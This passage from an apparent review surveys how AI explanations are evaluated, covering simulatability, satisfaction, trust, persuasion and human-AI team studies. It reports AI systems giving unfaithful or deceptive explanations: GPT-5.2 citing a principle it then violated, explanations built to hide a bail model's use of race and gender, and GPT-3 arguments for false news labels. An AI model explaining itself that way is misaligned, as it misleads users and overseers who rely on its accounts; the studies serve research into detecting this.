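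The original study replaced class names with labels such as "Class_0" to try to stop simulators from solving the task. Poché and colleagues found that this brings leakage back. They added a deliberately empty method that explains each output by naming its class. For example, if Class_0 stands for surgeons and the AI puts a biography there, the explanation is "surgeon". A simulator can use this to work out what the labels mean, but learns nothing about how the AI recognises surgeons. With class names hidden, the empty method scored 2 points higher than the best real method and about 14 points higher than no explanation.

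They recommend including an empty method like this in any study that hides class names, so that a real method gets credit only for doing better. They also recommend including more of the AI's mistakes in the test cases. If 80 of 100 cases were mistakes, a simulator that always gave the true label would score only 0.2. Tasks should be new or difficult enough that simulators can't solve them from memory. Researchers should use several simulators, preferably capable ones, report the results for each, and repeat the experiment often enough to get stable estimates. For any gain, researchers should report its size as well as whether it is statistically significant.

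The four simulators were small models by the standards of 2026 and didn't reason step by step before answering. The datasets were also probably in their training data. A larger model might make better use of explanations, but it would also be better at solving the task without them.

### Language models that explain their own answers

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) reports a more favourable result for explanations that language models write for their own outputs. The study used yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge. For example, a model says that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up question is whether they could if someone altered them to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. A judge predicts the model's answer to the follow-up, first without the model's explanation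 of its original answer and then with it.

The models that explained themselves were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, all well behind the leading models by 2026. Hong and Roth used two language models as judges. With explanations, the weaker judge's score rose by about 30 points on average and the stronger judge's by about 15.

These gains are less impressive than they look because the researchers counted it as a wrong answer when a judge declined to guess. One example is the stronger judge's results for GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, with follow-up questions that GPT-4 also wrote.

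| Stronger judge | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it answered | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| Accuracy on those questions | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| Score over all questions | 66.0% | 80.9% |

Most of the 15-point gain comes from the judge answering more questions. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to answer, it would have scored about 78% without explanations and 85% with them, which halves the gain. The explanations may still have helped, since the judge answered more questions without becoming less accurate, but less than the 15-point gain suggests.

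Hong and Roth also tested 28 volunteers on follow-ups to 50 questions, using GPT-4's explanations. The volunteers had to answer every question. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be due to chance. It might also be due to repetition, since they saw the same questions in both phases and there was no separate control group. Their average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

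Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations consistently improve prediction for both people and language models, but their data on people support a much weaker conclusion. With explanations, people's accuracy was 6 points higher on follow-ups that added background facts, but 2 points lower on those that GPT-3.5 had written. On follow-ups that reversed an assumption in the original question, as in the bowling example, people did worse than chance with or without explanations. The language models were also poor substitutes for the volunteers, matching their yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time.

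Mayne and colleagues provide stronger evidence for newer models. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to resign. For the altered version of each case, they used another real record that differed in at most two details. Five language models then predicted each model's answer for 7,000 such pairs. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, depending on which model was explaining itself.

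Because predictors that already do well have less room to improve, Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 80% to 86% is 6 points out of a possible 20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37% on this measure. A model's own explanations were also more helpful for predicting its decisions than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. A plausible justification of the answer could not have produced that difference, so the explanations probably contained some information about the particular model.

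The favourable results are consistent with those of Poché and colleagues if we separate a predictor's accuracy from the gain in accuracy that explanations bring. Poché and colleagues showed that a predictor can do well without an explanation, so high accuracy alone is no evidence that an explanation is good. Hong and Roth subtract the accuracy reached without explanations, as do Mayne and colleagues, and they still find some gain. Poché and colleagues found small gains too. In both their study and Hong and Roth's, explanations helped less where the predictor could already do well without them, either because the task was easy or because the predictor was strong.

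The remaining differences may come from what the explanations were about. Mayne and colleagues asked about cases very close to the one explained, while the simulators in Poché and colleagues' study had to generalise from explanations of a separate AI to new texts. But language models made all the larger gains. The only people in these three studies, Hong and Roth's volunteers, gained 2 points. They also had older explanations and different questions, so it isn't known how much the newer explanations would help people.

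Explanations can also improve predictions on average while some of them mislead. Mayne and colleagues report that between 5% and 15% of self-explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved and killed the men. Anyone who had believed the explanation would have predicted that it would drive on again. If the bank's letters had the same fault, they could improve applicants' predictions on average but lead some applicants to pay off the wrong debt.

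## Satisfaction, trust and persuasiveness as measures

Asking people to predict the bank's decisions takes careful preparation, and many will do badly even with a correct explanation. Asking them what they think of the explanation is much easier, but their answers may measure explanation satisfaction (how well they feel they understand the system), trust in the system, or persuasiveness (how much the explanation leads them to accept a particular output).

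If an explanation shows a loan officer at Ruth's bank that the model counts long employment against applicants, she may feel that she understands the model perfectly but trust it less. If the model has been right for years, she may trust it without feeling that she understands it. Even if she can overrule the model and has doubts about it in general, a well-written rationale may persuade her to accept one refusal when she is busy.

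Researchers don't always distinguish persuasiveness from satisfaction. Yang and colleagues define "persuasibility" as how useful an explanation is to people, and treat it as a measure of their satisfaction or of how easily they can follow the explanation. A low score could then mean that people disliked the explanation, couldn't follow it or had no use for it, and each problem would need a different remedy.

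### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman and colleagues wrote the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a questionnaire about the feeling of understanding. After using a system and receiving its explanations, users rate how much they agree with statements such as "the explanation has enough detail", "it seems complete" or "it is useful for my goals". Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that the scale closely resembles their goodness checklist, except that different people answer it.

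To test the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a DARPA programme meeting, most of them computer scientists or other researchers, to rate nine draft statements as essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. They converted the answers into a score from −1 to +1, where 0 means that half the raters found a statement essential or useful. Average scores for different groups of raters ranged from 0.43 to 0.60. The lowest average, 0.43, corresponds to about 72% of raters and is below the critical value of 0.50 that the researchers cite, though they describe the agreement as reasonably high. They left out the statement about irrelevant details because many raters found it confusing.

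So most of the raters thought the statements were relevant to satisfaction. Hoffman and colleagues also tested whether the scale gives higher scores to better explanations. Eight volunteers, all students or junior researchers at Hoffman's own institute, used it to rate the good and bad accounts of hurricane forecasting and similar pairs on cruise control and phone navigation. The good versions averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00.

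That is a large difference, but with eight people it could be due to chance. The published statistics don't settle this because they contradict each other. The report gives an F value (the difference between the versions relative to the variation among the volunteers) of .455 and a p-value below .08. With so few people, an F of .455 would give a p-value of about .5, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur about half the time even if the versions were equally satisfying. An F of 4.55 would give a p-value just under .08, so someone probably misplaced the decimal point. Even with that correction, the p-value is above the usual threshold of .05.

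The test also has a problem that more volunteers would not solve. The researchers could say that the scale worked only because they had already judged which explanations were good by some other standard. Their bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details as well as false statements, so the volunteers may have marked them down for the missing and irrelevant details without noticing the false statements. A harder test would pair true explanations with false ones that are equally detailed and relevant.

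### Explanations that contain no information

Suppose the bank writes to Ruth, "We declined your application because it did not meet our criteria for approval." The sentence has the form of a reason but gives her no information. Researchers call such explanations placebic, a term from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues. In that experiment, people at a photocopier readily let someone go ahead of them when the person said "because I have to make copies", as long as the favour was small.

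In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested empty explanations of this sort in an experiment on learning chess. Online participants practised on up to ten puzzles, and an AI assistant recommended the best move whenever they made a mistake. One group received only the recommendation. A second group also received an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third received a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". All three groups then tried up to five puzzles without help.

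Among the 96 participants who answered questions about the experience, satisfaction with the assistant did not differ significantly between groups (p = .851). But people who had seen useful explanations scored significantly higher on the test puzzles than those who had seen empty ones. This comparison leaves out 163 of the 371 attempts, because participants gave up, took more than five minutes or made more than ten mistakes. Excluding failures could have distorted the result, but it probably didn't, because the researchers excluded about 44% of attempts in every group.

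The abstract of *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* claims that most explanations increase satisfaction, whatever their quality. The experiment doesn't support this, because people who received no explanations were not significantly less satisfied than those who did. Shymanski and colleagues suspect the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. The experiment also can't show that the groups were equally satisfied, because each had only about 30 people.

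The same researchers used larger groups and a statistical test for equality in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025). They gave 189 Americans, in three groups of 63, descriptions of imaginary people. Participants had to say at what age each imaginary person should start claiming Social Security, the American state pension, to receive the most money over a lifetime. They did ten practice cases and ten test cases. An empty explanation might say that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits for this person. A useful one would say that the person should claim later, for larger monthly payments, because they will live a long time.

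| Explanations during practice | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Empty | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Useful | 2.95 | 2.52 |

In the test, the group with useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than the group with empty ones (p = .0025). It also made smaller errors than the group with no explanations, but that difference was not quite significant (p = .073). Yet the two groups that received explanations were about equally satisfied with the assistant. The researchers ruled out an average difference of half a point or more on a seven-point scale (p = .048).

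Shymanski and colleagues conclude that satisfaction alone is not enough to judge an explanation's quality. That is probably right, but two of the three statements behind their satisfaction score were about enjoying the assistant, which is different from feeling that one understands. Another set of statements, such as that the explanations "helped me understand the scenarios better", comes closer to Hoffman and colleagues' definition. Useful explanations scored slightly higher on these, but the researchers could establish neither a difference (p = .091) nor equality.

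People who made smaller errors also tended to rate the explanations as more helpful, though the correlation between rating and error was modest (−0.32). Satisfaction with the assistant had almost no relation to errors (−0.07). Satisfaction therefore seems to be no evidence of a good explanation, while a feeling of understanding may be weak evidence. Even that is open to doubt, because Shymanski and colleagues think people who did well may have given higher ratings whatever explanations they had read.

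In both experiments, the researchers wrote the explanations to teach people a task. The results may not carry over to explanations of how a complex model reached its output, where users have fewer chances to find out whether they have understood.

### Trust that a system hasn't earned

Hoffman and colleagues say that a minimal trust questionnaire asks whether people trust the machine's outputs and whether they would follow its advice. The two answers can differ. For example, a loan officer might follow advice she distrusts because the bank penalises her for overruling the model.

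Trust should depend on how reliable the system is, so a higher trust rating isn't always better. Suppose the bank's model is right about 95% of salaried applicants and 60% of self-employed ones. A good explanation might raise the loan officer's trust in the model for salaried applicants and lower it for self-employed ones, leaving her overall rating unchanged. A misleading explanation that raised her trust for both groups would score higher.

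Trust also changes with experience. Hoffman and colleagues describe a sceptical user who gains trust after a good explanation, then loses it when the system makes a mistake that no human would make. Further explanations may restore an appropriate level of trust. Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking about trust repeatedly, because a single questionnaire at the end of an experiment misses these changes.

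Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment by Eiband and colleagues with a system that recommended healthy food, in which empty explanations increased trust as much as real ones did. But the effect depends on the setting. In an experiment by Bingjie Liu, empty explanations increased trust only when people thought they came from a human rather than a machine.

In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed that researchers can design explanations to win trust that a model doesn't deserve. They built a model for bail decisions that used defendants' race and gender, then produced explanations that closely matched its outputs but cited correlated details instead of race and gender. People with legal training were much more willing to trust the model after reading these explanations than after reading one that showed its use of race and gender. The increase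 in trust was harmful, and the explanations' close match to the model's outputs did not prevent it.

### Wanting to see the film

Persuasiveness has been used as a measure for longer in recommender systems, which suggest films, books or products. In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000), Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl compared 21 ways of explaining a website's film recommendations. They ranked the explanations by how likely users said they would be to see the film. The highest-ranked explanation was a simple bar chart of how people with similar tastes had rated the film, with the good ratings in one group and the bad ones in another.

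This makes sense for a company that wants people to watch more films, but it serves viewers badly if they follow a persuasive recommendation and then hate the film. Bilgic and Mooney (2005) raised this objection in *Explaining Recommendations*, arguing that a good explanation lets people estimate accurately how much they will like something, so the rating they give beforehand should match the one they give after trying it.

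Suppose a viewer reads an explanation for each of four films and predicts how many stars out of five she will give the film. Later she watches the films and rates them. The table shows her predictions with three kinds of explanation.

| Film | Rating after watching | Expected with A | Expected with B | Expected with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
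| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.25 | 3.0 |

A is the best explanation by Herlocker and colleagues' measure because it makes her keenest to watch the films, but the worst by Bilgic and Mooney's because her ratings fall by an average of 1.5 stars once she has seen them. C was wrong about three of the four films, but its average error is zero because its overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The average size of the errors, ignoring their direction, is 1.5 stars for A, 1 for C and 0.25 for B.

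Bilgic and Mooney had participants rate books from an explanation alone, then rate them again after reading about them on a bookseller's website. A chart of similar users' ratings, the type of explanation that had done best in Herlocker and colleagues' comparison, led people to rate the books higher at first than they did after reading about them. Explanations based on the book's content or the user's own earlier ratings led to more accurate first ratings.

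The before-and-after test is a clear improvement on asking whether people want the item, but it still doesn't assess whether the explanation is true of the recommender. An honest plot summary could help a viewer predict her rating perfectly and reveal nothing about why the system chose that film for her. In *Tell Me the Good Stuff*, Ahmad, Hellgren and Said (2025) used explanations of this kind, based on features of popular films, not personal data. They asked 129 people how trustworthy, transparent, effective and satisfying they found explanations that gave only a film's good points and explanations that also gave its bad points. Perceived effectiveness is easier to collect than Bilgic and Mooney's measure but can't replace it, because people don't yet know whether the film will disappoint them.

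The test is also hard to apply to loans. A viewer finds out within two hours whether she likes a film, but a loan officer may wait three years to learn whether a borrower repays, and she never learns whether an applicant she refused would have repaid.

### How testing on people can favour persuasion

Explanations can become more persuasive and less faithful without anyone intending to mislead. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation matches the model as closely as its format allows, for example as closely as any decision tree of a given size could. A persuasive explanation gives up some of that accuracy to suit its readers. By this definition, a short and honest simplification counts as persuasive, so the label isn't always a criticism.

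Herman starts from evidence that people understand models better and trust them more when the models match their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, researchers who test explanations on people may reward explanations that agree with the mistake. Researchers then publish and build on the methods that score best and neglect the rest. Over time, the field could favour explanations that fit people's prejudices, without anyone intending it or knowing how much accuracy was lost.

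In Ruth's attribution table, most people would find it odd that the size of the loan counted in her favour. If the bank tested the table with and without that row, people might well prefer it without. The bank would then drop a true statement because it was surprising, although the developer looking for faulty records would have found it useful.

Herman's argument is conditional, and she doesn't measure how far this has happened. Her argument is also compatible with testing explanations on people. She suggests that researchers first produce the most accurate explanation they can and score its accuracy without involving people. They would then adapt it for its readers, for example by cutting a decision tree from 40 levels to 10. Anyone could compare the two versions to see what the adaptation lost.

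Her other suggestion is to build people's expectations into the method openly, as a penalty for disagreeing with them:

penalty = C × Σ (what the user expects − what the explanation implies)²

The sum runs over a set of cases, and C is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the user trusts her own judgment over the explanation. Her expectations have no influence on the explanation when C is 0, but a high C strongly favors explanations that match what she already believes. A formula like this could do a lot of harm if a bank used it to write letters, though an auditor could at least see the value of C. Herman admits that finding out what each user expects would be expensive and the result incomplete.

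Yang and colleagues share her worry. They count persuasibility as one of three general properties of a good explanation, but warn that pursuing satisfaction could lead to explanations that persuade users instead of interpreting the system.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

Language models have made persuasive explanations easy to produce, because they can write a fluent argument for almost any conclusion. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,192 people rated how much they believed true and false news headlines, before and after seeing an AI system's assessment. Some people saw only a wrong label, which called a true headline false or a false one true. Others also saw an explanation supporting the wrong label, which GPT-3 wrote after researchers gave it the opening words "This is false because" or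 "This is true because".

Comparing the two groups separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the label. The study found that deceptive systems with explanations were more convincing than honest ones and could increase belief in misinformation. GPT-3 was already an old model in 2024, so the result is best read as early evidence that invented reasons can change what people believe. It doesn't show how large the effect would be with 2026 models.

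Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, studied a similar effect in newer models, though not in people. Multimodal models can process images as well as text, and developers increasingly use them to judge other models' answers. The researchers gave 14 such models images, including medical scans and charts, each with a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The main test used 180 answers, 96 wrong and 84 right. The researchers varied only the explanation that came with each answer.

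| | No explanation | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that the judges rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Right answers that the judges rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% |

With explanations, the judges became more willing to accept every answer, right or wrong. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate this willingness from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones:

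d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. A judge with a higher d′ distinguishes right from wrong answers better, and a judge with a lower c accepts answers more readily. Using the averages in the table, d′ rises slightly with explanations, from about 0.54 to 0.61, while c falls from about −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues calculated both for each judge and found a clear average shift towards acceptance, but no clear change in the ability to distinguish right from wrong answers.

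Overall accuracy hardly showed the problem, because the judges' extra mistakes on wrong answers were mostly offset by fewer mistakes on right ones. It fell by less than two percentage points, from 58.3%. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, misled the judges no more on average than plain explanations did.

Generic explanations that contained no support for the particular answer made the judges slightly more likely to reject it, and explanations taken from a different question made them much more likely to reject it. So the judges responded to the content of the explanations, but relevant support made them more accepting even when the image contradicted it. In a separate set of easy questions, 93.2% of which the judges could answer correctly on their own, persuasive explanations still reduced their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

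The effect was much larger for open-source models than for commercial ones, and two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they had explanations. Telling judges to be cautious, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average, but the benefit varied by judge.

These results don't establish that people would respond in the same way, but they matter for studies that use a language model in place of human participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, for example, had a model rate explanations for rejected loan applicants. If the model favours anything plausible, it will rate plausible explanations highly even when they are unfaithful.

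The explanations in both studies are also arguments that an answer is correct, not accounts of how an AI system arrived at it. An argument about a headline can be sound even if it played no part in producing the label. Users who assume the system based its label on such an argument can be misled about the system as well as the headline.

### When persuading people is useful

Persuasion is defensible because people benefit from accepting an AI's output when it is right, and an accurate explanation that convinces nobody may go unused. Hoffman and colleagues recall that developers added explanations to early medical systems because doctors were unwilling to take the diagnoses on faith. They suggest that seeing how readily people adopt an explainable system may be the most direct way to evaluate it. But they also note that many users may be satisfied with shallow explanations when deciding whether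 to adopt a system, so adoption is limited evidence that the explanations are good.

The figures from Cai and colleagues support part of the defence, since explanations also led the judges to accept more right answers. Suppose that loan officers responded like these judges and that the bank's model was right in 90 of 100 cases. The officers would choose correctly in about 73 cases without explanations and about 82 with them. But an officer who accepted every output without reading it would be correct in 90. The explanations would help only by making officers defer to the model more often, so the bank could do better still by removing the officers. And if accepting a wrong output cost the bank eight times as much as rejecting a right one, the explanations would do more harm than good.

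Researchers can test whether an explanation does more than encourage deference by measuring how often people accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones, as Cai and colleagues recommend for AI judges. Suppose the bank shows its officers 100 of the model's recommendations on old loans with known outcomes. Of these recommendations, 80 were right and 20 were wrong.

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
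|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 56 | 68 | 64 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 8 | 11 | 5 |
| All outputs accepted (of 100) | 64 | 79 | 69 |
| Correct choices by the officers (of 100) | 68 | 77 | 79 |

Explanation A is more persuasive, so it would look better in a study that reported only total acceptance. Explanation B persuades officers less often, but mostly when the output is correct. Officers also make more correct choices in total with B, though the difference is so small that the bank might think the two explanations are about equally good. Only the row for wrong outputs shows that A increases overreliance, which means accepting wrong outputs, while B reduces it.

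The bank would need many more than 20 wrong outputs to be sure of this, because chance could easily explain a difference between 11 and 5. It could add more of the model's mistakes to the test, but officers who kept seeing bad recommendations might become more suspicious than they are at work.

Ruth can't accept or overrule the model's output, but she can decide whether to challenge it. The bank could therefore compare complaint rates between applicants whose records contained errors and applicants whose records were correct. A letter that reduced complaints equally in both groups would have persuaded people not to complain, including those with good reason to. A more informative letter would lead more people with faulty records to challenge the decision, and the bank would have to count those complaints as a success.

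## The performance of human-AI teams as a measure

The bank could also count how many of its officers' final decisions are right. This measures team performance, the quality of the decisions a person makes with the AI's help. If the team does better than both the officer alone and the model alone, researchers call this complementary performance.

Many researchers prefer this measure because explanations are often promoted as a way to help people decide when to follow an AI and when to overrule it, and the measure tests that use. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) add in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that a rational developer would pair a person with an AI only if the pair did better than either alone. They also warn that substitute tasks, such as guessing the model's output, can mislead researchers about which explanations improve decisions.

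A related aim is appropriate reliance, which usually means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to this definition with an example about loans. Two applicants have identical details, and the AI predicts that neither will default, but one does. By the usual definition, a loan officer who accepted both predictions relied on the AI appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, although she had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld would call her reliance appropriate if she accepts the output whenever she can expect the AI to do better than she would. This is fairer to the officer, but researchers then have to estimate how well she and the AI would each do on cases of that kind. They can measure team performance without this estimate, because luck largely averages out over many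 loans.

### How an empty explanation can raise the score

Suppose a person who is right 60% of the time alone gets advice from an AI that is right 90% of the time. She accepts the advice in half of all cases and decides for herself in the rest. If her acceptance has nothing to do with who is right, then:

team accuracy = a × q + (1 − a) × h

Here a is the share of cases in which she accepts the advice, q is the AI's accuracy and h is her own. The team scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, or 75%. Now the AI adds a sentence without content, such as "This recommendation follows from a careful analysis of the case." She finds it reassuring and accepts 80% of the advice, whether it is right or wrong. Although she has learned nothing, the team's score rises to 84%.

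The team's gain in accuracy equals the rise in the person's acceptance of the AI's advice multiplied by the difference between the AI's accuracy and the person's. Greater acceptance therefore helps only when the AI is more accurate than the person.

| AI's accuracy | Team when she accepts 50% | Team when she accepts 80% | Effect of the empty sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 84% | +9 points |
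| 60% | 60% | 60% | None |
| 50% | 55% | 52% | −3 points |

A team whose score is the average of its two members' scores cannot beat its better member. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that people can beat their unaided accuracy just by always following a more accurate AI.

For a team to do better than either the person or the AI alone, the person has to accept right advice more often than wrong advice. Suppose the person and the AI are each right 60% of the time, and the person accepts 80% of the AI's right answers but only 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 cases, the person accepts 48 right answers and 16 wrong ones. The person decides the other 36 alone and gets about 22 right, so the team scores about 70%.

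### Earlier studies with a superior AI

Bansal and colleagues examined earlier experiments in which explanations had improved team performance. When a paper reported several experiments, they chose the one in which people and the AI were closest in ability.

| Task | Measure | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake reviews (first study) | Accuracy | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
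| Spotting fake reviews (second study) | Accuracy | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Guessing income category | Accuracy | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting loan defaults | Score scaled from 0 (person) to 1 (AI) | 0 | 1 | 0.682 |
| Predicting low blood oxygen | Ability to rank cases by risk (AUC) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Judging nutrition | Accuracy | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Quiz questions | No figures | – | Better than top players | – |
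| Predicting house prices | Average error (lower is better) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In every case where figures are available, the AI alone did best. In the first study of fake reviews, people could have reached the team's score by accepting about 65% of the AI's answers at random and judging the rest as accurately as they did alone. The team's score doesn't show whether they did this.

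Bansal and colleagues consider Bilgic and Mooney's experiment with book recommendations a possible exception, which probably did achieve complementary performance. But the experiment didn't compare the explanations with something simpler, such as showing only the book's title or the system's predicted rating.

### An AI no better than the people

Bansal and colleagues removed the advantage of blind acceptance by choosing test questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. Two were to decide whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and the third was to answer reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test. After screening, each condition had about 100 people. (For the law-school questions, the paper's pass rate of 35% would leave far fewer, so one of its figures is probably wrong.)

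One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's answer and its confidence, such as "62.7%". The remaining groups also saw an explanation, of one of three kinds:

- reasons for the AI's answer only
- reasons for its answer and for the next most likely one
- an adaptive version, which gave reasons for the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low

For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted text. LIME selected the words to highlight, except in one additional group, where a researcher chose a short, convincing phrase for each side. For the law-school questions, no automatic method produced reasonable explanations, so the researchers wrote short arguments, based partly on a preparation book.

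Workers learned after each answer whether they had been right. Those judging reviews earned a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which they couldn't reach by following an AI that was right 84% of the time.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law-school questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| People alone, in a pilot | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Gain from the AI's answer and confidence, relative to people alone in the main study | about 9% | 2.2% | 20.1% |
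| Adding reasons for the AI's answer | No significant change (p = .24) | No significant change (p = .22) | No significant change (p = .64) |

Every group that had the AI's help achieved complementary performance, but explanations didn't significantly increase it. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw reasons for that answer. Adaptive explanations made no significant difference on any task, and neither did replacing LIME's highlights with the researcher's.

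On beer reviews and law-school questions, reasons for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. A beer review is either positive or negative, so anyone who answers wrongly when the AI is wrong has agreed with it. The explanations therefore increased overreliance on the AI in the beer-review task.

Book reviews were the exception, where reasons for the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. People could easily spot most of its mistakes on books, and workers may have learned to discount its advice. In a sample of their comments, 30% said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% for the law-school questions. These results rest on few mistakes, since the AI was wrong about only 8 reviews in each set and 7 of the law-school questions.

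People also liked help that didn't improve their decisions. In the beer review task, 70% of people who saw the adaptive version with the researcher's highlights called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

The experiment is strong evidence against assuming that an explanation helps people judge an AI's advice because it improves their performance with an AI that is more accurate than they are. It is weaker evidence about doctors or loan officers, because the participants were online workers doing short text tasks. It also measured only accuracy. Of the workers who mentioned using the highlights, roughly three in ten said they used them to read faster, and a bank might value faster reading even if its loan officers made no better decisions.

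### Results across many experiments

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers in a meta-analysis. The experiments gave 370 effect sizes, because an experiment with several conditions gives more than one. The meta-analysis measured each effect with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results vary, with a correction for small samples.

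Human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone, whether that was the person or the AI (g = −0.23). When people were more accurate than the AI, teams did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, teams did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. In one set of experiments they cite, people got about 81% of bird pictures right, the AI about 73% and the team about 90%. For fake hotel reviews, the AI again got about 73% right, while people got 55% and the team 69%.

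Team performance did not differ significantly between experiments that gave explanations and those that didn't. However, this compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had harder tasks or a weaker AI. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) avoided much of this problem by including only studies with a control group. Its most relevant comparison is between people who got AI advice with an explanation and people who got the advice alone, and covers about 7,700 participants in classification tasks.

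Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. In the beer-review task, where individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 or 6 points, that would be about half a percentage point. The benefit fell from 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias to 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. The benefit did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and sets of examples.

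Even a real gain of 0.09 needn't mean that people got better at spotting wrong advice. Haag counted correct decisions, so if the AI was more accurate than the people in some of the studies, simply accepting its advice more often could have produced part of the gain.

People may need feedback on their answers before they can make good use of explanations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. Teams that had explanations without this feedback did worse than their better member (g = −0.31). Teams that had both tended to do better than their better member (g = 0.3), but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48).

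None of these experiments varied the feedback, so something else about them could account for the difference. Good team performance in experiments with feedback and explanations also doesn't show that the explanations helped. Bansal and colleagues provided both, and their teams outperformed people alone and the AI alone, but the teams did about as well when people saw the AI's confidence without explanations.

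### Newer experiments with language models

Most of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, and its latest run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The results are much the same. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. The agents may have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

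This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. Even an empty explanation can improve a team's result on this comparison whenever the AI is more accurate than the person. Vaccaro and colleagues report no such link between explanations and a team outperforming the better of the person and the AI.

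An experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 measured the effects of right and wrong AI advice separately. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), lay people and primary care doctors diagnosed skin conditions from pictures with different kinds of AI help. When the AI was right, explanations written by a language model improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the AI's answer alone did. When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 21.1% with explanations and by 14.6% with the answer alone. If these figures are percentage points, lay people would do better with explanations than without any AI only if the AI was right more than about 61% of the time.

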